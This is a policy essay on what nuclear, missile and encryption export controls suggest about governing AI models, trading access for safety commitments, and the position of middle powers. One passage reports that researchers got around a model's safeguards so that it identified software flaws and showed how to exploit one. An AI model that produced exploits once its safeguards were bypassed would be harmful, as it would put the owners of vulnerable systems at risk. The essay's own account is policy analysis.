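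India meanwhile made itself less dependent on foreign fuel. Most of its later reactors followed a Canadian design that burns natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. When the Canadians left a second reactor in Rajasthan unfinished, Indian engineers completed it in 1981 and then built more like it. Isolation held back nuclear power, because India has little good uranium ore and could not import any. In 2008 nuclear power supplied only about 3 percent of its electricity, and its reactors ran at around half capacity. But isolation didn't stop the weapons programme, and India tested five more devices in 1998.

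In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule at the urging of the United States, which by then wanted India as a strategic partner. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, to inspectors and to continue its pause in testing. It kept inspectors out of the other eight and its military plants. India obtained foreign fuel while keeping its weapons, which among NPT members only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states could do. A country with a strong national AI programme that expects similar treatment has a reason to stay outside an agreement until the members need its cooperation.

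The comparison with AI holds for only some kinds of dependence. India's enriched-uranium reactors needed new fuel regularly, just as Abu Dhabi's cloud needs Oracle every day, but a ministry that has downloaded Llama needs nothing further from Meta to keep running it. India also took 14 years to get from a working reactor to a nuclear test, whereas a ministry can adapt an open-weight model in about a week.

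### Giving up the most dangerous step

The plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the countries that supply nuclear technology to stop selling enrichment and plutonium-extraction technology to countries that did not already have it. The suppliers could not agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so the Obama administration tried to write such limits into some agreements with individual countries.

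The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest version in 2009, when it gave up enrichment and plutonium extraction on its territory in a binding agreement with the United States. In return, it got access to American nuclear technology. The agreement also lets the UAE ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal. In December 2009 a South Korean consortium won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four reactors partly based on American designs. All four were operating by 2024 and supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. Taiwan made a similar promise, but Vietnam refused to make a binding one.

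The UAE gave up little that it needed when it promised not to enrich uranium, because it could buy fuel from several countries and a small programme can hardly justify the expense of enriching its own. AI has no equally clear dividing line. A government that gave up frontier training could still download a dangerous model. The UAE also now trains and publishes its own models, so a similar promise on AI would require it to give up far more than the nuclear one did.

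The United Arab Emirates made its nuclear promise after the embarrassment of Dubai's role as a trading hub for A. Q. Khan. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how Khan's Dutch centrifuge designs spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. His network ordered parts from workshops in several countries, including Malaysia, so that no single government saw the whole order. In October 2003 American, British and other officials diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its programme. Smugglers of AI chips also need ships and middlemen, but officials cannot stop a model's weights at a port.

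### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

The Indian case suggests that exporters of peaceful technology help create the dangers they later try to control. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested that idea on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, using statistics and case studies. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood of both.

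Nicholas Miller's 2017 article reaches a different conclusion about power stations. Miller looked at each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 and asked whether it began a weapons programme soon afterwards:

| Country's situation | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
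| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, but the 0.51 percent is only four cases out of 780. Rich industrial countries are more able to build power stations and bombs. When Miller allowed for that, countries with a nuclear power programme had 40 percent higher odds of seeking weapons, a difference that could easily be chance. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Among states that did seek the bomb, four of the nine with a power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

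Fuhrmann counts every kind of civilian cooperation, including nuclear power agreements signed by more than twenty countries that never started building a reactor. Miller counts only power reactors and leaves out research reactors such as Cirus, which produced India's plutonium. Power stations may therefore add little risk even though research help adds some. The data contain only about 15 new weapons programmes, too few to settle the question for a particular country.

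Miller suggests two reasons why nuclear power programmes might keep countries from building weapons. Foreign intelligence agencies can watch a programme's reactors, scientists and purchases, and other countries can damage it with sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries operated power reactors, but only 12 made the fuel rods for the most common type. A national AI programme that buys chips every few years, or depends on a foreign cloud, is exposed to both monitoring and sanctions. A programme that runs downloaded weights on chips it already owns largely avoids them.

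### Sanctions that worked before anyone saw them

Miller's earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), explains why sanctions can look ineffective even when they work. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible by writing them into law. States that depended on the United States for trade or protection then had strong reasons not to start a weapons programme. The states that went ahead had little to lose from sanctions, so sanctions rarely stopped them.

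Suppose ten governments consider building nuclear weapons, and the threat of sanctions deters the seven that depend on the United States. The other three go ahead, and sanctions fail to stop any of them. A record of imposed sanctions would then show three failures and no successes, although the threat prevented seven of the ten programmes.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested the argument with data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He reports nearly a dozen new weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple since. Other changes in those years, including the spread of the NPT, could explain part of the drop. Bell and colleagues (2023) also attribute American success partly to cooperation with the Soviet Union. That cooperation left clients of either power with fewer places to turn for help, and an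 AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could have the same effect.

A threat of punishment also has to come with a believable promise to stop if the target complies. CNAS (2019) argued that Washington had punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even when they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes, which made it harder to persuade others that compliance would bring relief. Governments that have watched American chip rules change with each administration have similar reasons to doubt American promises.

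### Centrifuges that states built unaided

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, argues that technology stopped being the main barrier to nuclear proliferation decades ago. He studied the history of centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that almost any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials, because ordinary machine tools had caught up with what was once the state of the art. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently. Hidden centrifuge programmes are also very hard to detect.

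The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* takes the opposite view of the cases that worried governments most, holding that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit purchases. Both accounts may be right about what these states did, since a government may smuggle parts to save time even if it could eventually make them. Export controls would then delay the state, and the length of the delay would depend on the engineers it already had. Kemp accepts that some states lack the institutions to run a research programme, and gives Libya, which had Khan's help, as the clearest example.

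Most countries that could build a nuclear weapon have chosen not to. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that they probably value good economic and political relations more than a weapon, particularly if nobody threatens them. Kemp recommends changing states' motives by reducing the threats they face and making the weapon shameful to own. Miller's evidence supports much of this, since sanctions also work by making a weapon's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Kemp and Miller differ mainly over whether controlling the technology itself still helps much.

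For AI, this means that a government can still have leverage over a country after losing leverage over its technology. South Korea can train its own models, but it still relies on American troops for its defence. Washington could in principle make that protection conditional on safe AI. The threat to withdraw protection was believable over nuclear weapons because a new nuclear state would have changed the regional military balance. It would be much less believable over a language model, unless the model was clearly capable of mass harm.

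Most governments can do without nuclear weapons, but nearly all of them want AI for ordinary public services, so they could not be shamed into giving it up altogether. A norm would have to prohibit something narrower, such as helping to make biological weapons or publishing a model that can help make them.

### A rocket engine for India

Missile controls apply the same idea to rockets, which can launch satellites or warheads. The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 and agreed to be strictest about rockets that could carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, roughly what an early nuclear warhead would need.

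In 1991 India's space agency ordered cryogenic engines, which burn very cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, from the Russian company Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions on both organisations in 1992. The next year Russia agreed to deliver finished engines without the manufacturing technology, and the United States opened the way to more cooperation with Russia in space. India first successfully flew its own cryogenic engine in January 2014.

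The delay did little to limit India's missiles. Cryogenic fuel boils away and takes a long time to load, so it suits satellite launches much better than weapons. India's Agni missiles mostly burn solid fuel, and the country tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres in 2012, before its cryogenic engine worked. By the time India joined the control regime in 2016, denial had held back its civilian programme more than its military one. A limit on training compute might have a similar effect if it stopped a country from building a national language model but left its secret service free to adapt a downloaded one.

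The 1993 compromise is roughly like selling a model's answers without handing over its weights. But India could not copy a finished engine by looking at it and could use each engine for only one launch, whereas a state that obtains a model's weights even once can run them indefinitely.

### Encryption, the good that copies itself

Encryption is a closer precedent for model weights, because it is software. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. Each additional bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities that an attacker has to try. For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits unless they had special permission. A machine that tries a billion keys a second would need the following times to go through them all:

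| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

Until the end of 1996, American law classified strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. US officials investigated Zimmermann for three years over a possible illegal export and closed the case in 1996 without charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters published the program's source code in book form. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a later version and legally rebuilt the program there.

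The controls were also hurting American companies. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. At the end of 1996, the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list and allowed exports with 56-bit keys if companies promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys, a condition it later dropped in stages. In 1999 an appeals court panel held that source code could be protected speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export consumer products with keys of any length after a single review, and let people post source code online if they notified the authorities.

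The Wassenaar Arrangement, a supplier regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods founded in 1996, has an even broader exemption. It does not control software in the public domain, meaning software released without restrictions on passing it on. Published weights would probably qualify, as they did under the American rule of 2025. To control the release of models through Wassenaar, governments would have to change a principle that also protects ordinary open-source software. Wassenaar's members, which include Russia but not China, decide by consensus.

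The export rules also did lasting damage. Software makers had built 40-bit encryption and other weak options into web browsers and servers for foreign users, and many systems still supported them long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some browsers and servers to use these options. A government that required companies to publish deliberately weakened models might similarly weaken the tools its own hospitals use for defence.

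The comparison with encryption makes controlling model weights look more hopeless than it is. In the 1990s, anyone with a computer and a textbook could write a strong encryption program, but only a few dozen organisations can train a leading model. PGP came from one person, Zimmermann, and ran on a home computer. Moonshot and Alibaba, by contrast, are companies that Beijing can instruct, and the largest open models need expensive chips to run. Strong encryption also has little room to improve, since a 128-bit key is already infeasible to guess. Models keep improving, so an agreement on the next release still matters after its predecessor's weights have spread.

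Encryption is also mainly a defence. Its spread made police work harder, but it protected banks, shops and private messages, so most governments eventually gained from allowing it. Models that can attack networks also help defenders, but it is less certain that they help defenders more than attackers, so a government should be slower to conclude that releasing them is harmless.

### Why some technologies are easier to control

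Governments lost control of encryption but not of long-range missiles, though both are dual-use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain such differences by a technology's distinguishability (how easily outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use) and its integration (how widely armies and economies use it). If the two uses look alike, parties to an agreement need more information to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing will learn about many others, so governments resist letting them in. Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control.

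They sorted 24 weapon technologies into 29 episodes, since some technologies changed over time, and compared each with the agreements that states had reached or abandoned. The results fit their expectations strongly in 23 episodes, moderately in one and neither way in five. The authors made the judgements themselves, and other causes often pointed the same way, so these numbers overstate how well the theory would predict a new case. They are still useful for showing which problem blocks an agreement:

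| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow use | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Widespread use | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons and drones since 2006: no agreements |

States could tolerate nuclear inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of their military and economy. An IAEA inspector who measures uranium learns almost nothing about a country's tanks. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement on a technology that is widely used in both sectors and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and it has no verification system.

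Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one from outside, and a look inside could reveal secrets about everything else that uses it. They treat AI as one technology, though, and leave out components such as microprocessors, along with cryptology, because neither is a weapon by itself. The parts of a national AI programme face different obstacles:

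| Part of the programme | Can outsiders tell what the rules allow from what they ban? | What would inspection expose? | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing weights | Yes, once testers have measured the model | Almost nothing, since the file is public | Missiles since 1970 |
| Owning chips | Yes, if the rule limits only their number | Size and location of clusters | Nuclear material |
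| Using a data centre | Not without access to its records or work | Possibly customers, data and models | Nuclear plants if isolated, satellites if shared |
| Holding private weights | No | Possibly military and commercial secrets | Cyber weapons |

A limit on chip numbers can be checked by counting machines, without having to tell their uses apart. This makes it easier to check than a ban on a kind of training, but it also restricts harmless work. A secret model is the hardest case, since a government can move it on a portable drive and would have to reveal a great deal to prove what it is for. The scheme also doesn't account for copying, which matters because a publisher can't recall a model the way the owner of an illegal missile can destroy it.

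Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour when they cannot limit a technology. For example, governments could agree not to attack one another's hospitals or power grids with AI, and judge compliance by whether such attacks occurred. This would not require inspectors inside national laboratories, but the parties could respond only after an attack, and only if they could tell who was responsible.

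A technology can also become easier or harder to limit by agreement. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger, so Washington stopped demanding inspections and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellites became harder to limit. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, when satellites had few uses. Three later rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, after armies and businesses had come to depend on space and the same spacecraft could repair or wreck a satellite.

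Data centres could follow either path. If a government trains models on one cluster and serves its ministries from another, inspectors can check the training site without seeing tax records or military plans. If everything runs on the same machines, the government will have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Many national clusters are still being planned, and separating training from government services would be much cheaper now than after the army, hospitals and tax office start using them.

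## Can access be traded for safety commitments?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that accept inspectors can buy reactors and fuel. The AI equivalent, called assured access, would be a promise of continued use of foreign models or chips. In return, a government might agree to guard model weights against theft, test its national model before release, or keep a dangerous one private. The promise would come mostly from the United States, whose companies make the strongest closed models. A change in American law can end such a promise, as it did with the fuel promised for India's Tarapur reactors. America's allies had a similar experience with AI in June 2026.

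### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a model called Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in their own software, and they found more than 10,000 serious ones. On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining, so this was a small version of assured access, run by a company. The Financial Times named fourteen of the countries, including France, Japan, India and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

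On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in the security project. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic switched off both versions for everyone but kept its other models running. These presumably included Mythos Preview, so the partner organisations may have lost less than the headlines suggested.

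Anthropic explained the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a company that usually publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the order responded to an ability that foreigners could already get from a Chinese model.

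On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but its letter did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first and was still discussing access for foreign ones with the government four days later. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few partners whose names it had shared with the government. Carnegie researchers later wrote that the government had barred a public release, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) OpenAI described the government's action as a request and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

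The US government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. It later dropped the limit on OpenAI too. Anthropic had meanwhile promised American agencies earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious safeguard failures, and computing time for testing. Anthropic thus traded safety commitments for permission to sell, but the foreign governments whose institutions had lost access had no part in the deal. They also could not read the order, which Washington had not published when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared.

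### What governments said and did

Politicians reacted within days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the country's AI capability was now the central question for national defence. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions, but Washington reportedly did not intend to grant Britain's (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*).

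The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. President Macron urged the US not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that its AI companies could lose value if they switched off access (Newsday, 2026). The leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). The White House now has a programme of that name for companies, but outsiders find it hard to understand, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

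The best test of what governments could get came later that month, when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The EU joined even though, according to Reiners (2026) in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Viola did not get his top request, guaranteed access to advanced chips and models.

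| Step | Date | Connection to the cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund | April 2026 | Began before it |
| EU technology sovereignty package, with a target of €422 billion over ten years | 3 June | Began before it |
| G7 talks on trusted partners | Mid-June | Direct response, with no guarantee by October |
| EU joins Pax Silica | Late June | Sought a guarantee and got none |
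| EU and Canada plan a partnership | October | One of several causes |

None of these is a national AI programme that changed because of the cut-off. The share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner rose between April and August, but this is weak evidence of an effect because the cut-off came about halfway through that period. Budgets and data centres take years to plan, so six months may be too short to see an effect.

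Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that unilateral control could increase American leverage for a while and then push allies to depend less on American AI. Reiners thinks Europeans misread the episode. He argues that Washington used the only tool it had after a security scare, and that it could coerce allies in less self-destructive ways than ordering its own companies to stop selling. He also complains that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit, although Washington had lifted the restrictions on all the models involved by the time he wrote. He may be right about American motives, but losing a model for 19 days does a hospital the same harm whatever the motive.

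### What a promise of access is worth

Suppose a government believes it will keep its access with probability *a* if it accepts the safety commitments and *b* if it refuses. Let *V* be the value of access, over and above what the country could do with models it can download, and *C* the burden of the commitments. Accepting makes sense if

(*a* − *b*) × *V* > *C*.

If the government puts *a* at 90 percent and *b* at 80, access must be worth ten times the burden. If refusing would probably mean losing access, with *b* at 20 percent, access need only be worth about 1.4 times the burden. A bargain therefore needs a supplier that reliably gives access to governments that comply and withholds it from those that refuse. In June the United States made no such distinction. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along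 with everyone else for 19 days, during which *a* and *b* were both zero.

Researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment discussed the bargain at a workshop on 17 June, five days after the order. Stanford FSI's memo on the discussion describes an opening for the United States, because governments that can do most things with "good enough" models may still want the best ones for a few purposes. It also describes three obstacles. One is that many governments do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust they will rely on being able to retaliate against the supplier.

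A second obstacle is that many states have nothing to trade. The memo mentions India's data and Brazil's energy as things Washington might want, but leaves open what leverage other states have. One possibility is restraint. South Korea could offer not to publish a strong model, but Ghana has no such model to withhold. Trading access for restraint would also reward governments for getting close to a dangerous capability, much as India got its nuclear exemption after it had built the bomb.

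The third is that debates about sovereignty rarely concern catastrophic risk. Governments in poorer countries worry more about AI displacing informal workers and reducing what their labour earns in global supply chains. A commitment about engineered pandemics would look to them like a foreign priority, which raises *C*. They are easier to persuade on protection against hacking because it helps the country that accepts it. The organisations that joined Anthropic's security project, for example, accepted conditions to repair their own systems.

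A government can also try to give the supplier more to lose from a cut-off. Forethought, a research non-profit, suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, use American AI widely, and buy shares in the companies. Hosting looks the strongest option, because the host could withhold power or permits if access stopped. But an American order binds an American company wherever its servers are, so the host could still be cut off, though it could retaliate. Wide use takes time to build up. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Washington acted, and few organisations can have come to rely on it.

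A promise of access also has to cover future models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in Britain's hacking tests within about five months, so guaranteed access to Mythos 5 alone would have given a country only about a five-month head start.

### Rival offers

The US government is also trying to get foreigners to use American AI, which makes strict conditions harder to impose. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies can get preferential export licences and help with financing and winning contracts abroad (GPPi, *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe*, 2026). GPPi, a Berlin think tank, noted in August that the programme's exact shape was still unknown, so Washington could still add safety conditions. But the programme is meant to win sales, which gives Washington a reason to keep any conditions light. If governments expect to be able to buy American AI whatever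 they do about safety, *b* rises and safety commitments gain them little.

According to Stanford FSI's memo, the US government probably could not run a complex programme of this kind, because bodies such as the Export-Import Bank are hard to use for that purpose. The memo says the quality of American products will probably attract more customers than any official scheme, unless unpredictable policy drives them away.

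Chinese companies compete by giving models away, which lowers *V*. Reiners thinks Europeans may find Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi irresistible because they perform about as well as American models and are much cheaper to run. They also have no foreign operator who could switch them off. Every safety condition Washington adds to its offer makes the Chinese one look better, unless Beijing adds a similar condition.

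China's draft export catalogue would let Beijing trade access for safety commitments, but it has little motive to do so while free models help it win over governments that Washington has alarmed. Relying on China is also risky. Chatham House points out that a country that aligns with either superpower has little room for manoeuvre if that power's priorities change.

### Four possible worlds

The value of access depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) build four scenarios by varying the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. Their Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap, and the other three scenarios cover the remaining combinations.

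| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What an offer of access could buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Almost any commitment, if Washington still wants to make the offer |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Substantial commitments that last for years |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Narrow security commitments, for a head start of some months |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Very little |

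In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies develop systems that others cannot copy, because those companies have the compute and can prevent distillation. A state without access would fall behind quickly, so *V* is very large. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect American security agencies to limit who gets the best models, which lowers *a*. One reason, given in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, is that a government that expects AI to win wars will treat its best models as weapons and keep them from third countries. Middle powers in this world would accept nearly any terms for access, but few of them might be offered it.

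Trading access for safety commitments works best when frontier AI advances slowly and stays far ahead of the models anyone can download. Suppliers and customers would have time to put each side's obligations in writing, and a government that broke its promises could not simply wait for an equally capable open model. Washington could reserve the strongest models for countries that protect weights well and test their own systems.

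If progress is fast and the gap between open and closed models is small, a ministry can run its offices on an open model and needs closed ones mainly for defence. An early look at new hacking abilities is valuable to a country with a power grid to protect, but hardly enough to make it stop publishing its own models. If progress is slow and the gap is small, open models are good enough for nearly everyone, and the useful inducements are things that can't be downloaded, such as chips and engineers.

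Present conditions look closest to the third scenario, because progress is very fast and open models trail by three to eight months. The speed of progress and the size of the gap are linked, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge. By Mozilla's estimate, closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do. If progress doubled in speed and the lag in months stayed the same, that ratio would rise to about three (1.74²). Faster progress could therefore turn today's world into something like Chokepoint World even if open models fell no further behind in months.

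### Can middle powers bargain for themselves?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that a position at a chokepoint in the supply chain is useful in almost every scenario. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the related proposal that a country look for a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects, and build its economic and foreign policy around that sector.

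Such leverage has already worked once, in a limited way. France held up the EU's entry into Pax Silica until it had informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on the machines ASML sells. Europe kept control over its own technology but could not get a promise about what it wanted to buy. According to Stanford FSI's memo, a country may be able to use this kind of leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers.

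The most ambitious proposal, backed by the London AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, would use middle powers' leverage to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The argument is that these countries can't win a race against the United States or China, and none of them alone can make either stop. Their safety would then depend on one superpower winning without a war, keeping control of its AI, and afterwards respecting the sovereignty of countries it no longer needed. A coalition might have enough weight to demand a halt. According to Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the plan would include threatening to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure.

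Leicht credits the proposal with being honest about what forcing a halt from outside would take, but thinks those requirements show why it would fail. The plan has no "off-ramps", or points at which a member could back down without losing everything. It also asks very different governments to risk their economies for a global cause when their budgets are strained and they are trying to preserve their standing. Americans would take offence at foreigners trying to regulate their industry without American voters' consent, which would make ordinary treaties harder to reach.

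His most serious objection is that members would be rewarded for defecting. Washington could offer assured access to the first member to leave, which would also escape retaliation. If ten members each have an independent 90 percent chance of holding firm, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With three members it is 73 percent. A small group that controls essential parts of the chip supply would therefore be more likely to hold together than a broad one, but the Netherlands and Taiwan would risk their largest companies and, in Taiwan's case, American protection against China.

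Leicht anticipates the reply that the danger is grave enough to justify even an effort that is unlikely to succeed. He answers that the same money and people could do more to help middle powers defend themselves against misuse and cope with economic disruption. Supporters of a similar effort, a call for "red lines" at the United Nations, say that a text agreed early will be useful once AI becomes a major political issue. Events in 2026 partly support this view. AI became a major issue, and Washington and Beijing began to talk about safety, but they started from Bessent's proposals and did not need a text from anyone else.

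Leicht also concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage". He calls using it economically suicidal but thinks a desperate government might do it anyway. That possibility gives Washington some reason to offer middle powers better terms first. A coalition would also have a better chance if it demanded less, such as published grounds for any cut-off or a place in the US-China incident channel. A member that changed its mind would then not have to fear ruin.

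### Sharing a frontier model

Some Europeans want to build an alternative together. After the cut-off, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht supports a much larger project in which a group of allied democracies would spend about $500 billion over four years on their own frontier models. For the G7 without the United States, that is roughly 0.6 percent of economic output a year. It is also slightly more than the EU hopes its June package will attract over ten years for chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software combined, and the European Commission has not settled how to finance that package.

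In February, Leicht and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued instead that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies (*The Race Worth Winning*, 2026). That strategy is much cheaper, but it makes a country more dependent on access and so more willing to accept conditions for it.

Members of a group building a shared model would be tempted to defect early. They would pay for years before they had anything as good as the American models they could already rent, and each would prefer the others to pay. If the group published the weights, a country that had contributed nothing would get the same model. If it kept them private, members would need rules about who ran the servers and who could cut off whose access, which would recreate the original problem within the group. According to Stanford FSI's memo, Washington might also see an independent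 AI stack as a threat to its security and break up the coalition by offering members separate deals. Britain would be an obvious target because of its close intelligence ties with the United States.

The project would have mixed effects on a safety agreement. It would add another frontier developer, which is why, according to Leicht, safety advocates have been reluctant to support a European one. But inspectors could check one large shared site more easily than a dozen national clusters, and the site's owners could bring a strong model of their own to negotiations over limits.

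### Sharing the work of testing

Joint testing costs far less and gives members few reasons to leave, because each receives the others' results and would have to do all the testing itself if it left. A government might still hide an embarrassing result about its own national model, but if the model's weights were public, its partners could discover the result by running the same test.

Closed models are harder to test because testers need the developer's cooperation. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

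This dispute affected Britain, the only country outside the United States whose testers had regular early access to the strongest American models. In return, the British institute's findings help developers repair their safeguards. That may be why the White House relented, although no official has said so. Other institutes could offer skills the British one lacks, such as testing in Kiswahili or Telugu. An institute that American companies find useful has a better chance of early access than one that only asks for it, but its country's hospitals and power companies would still need a separate promise before they could rely on the same models.
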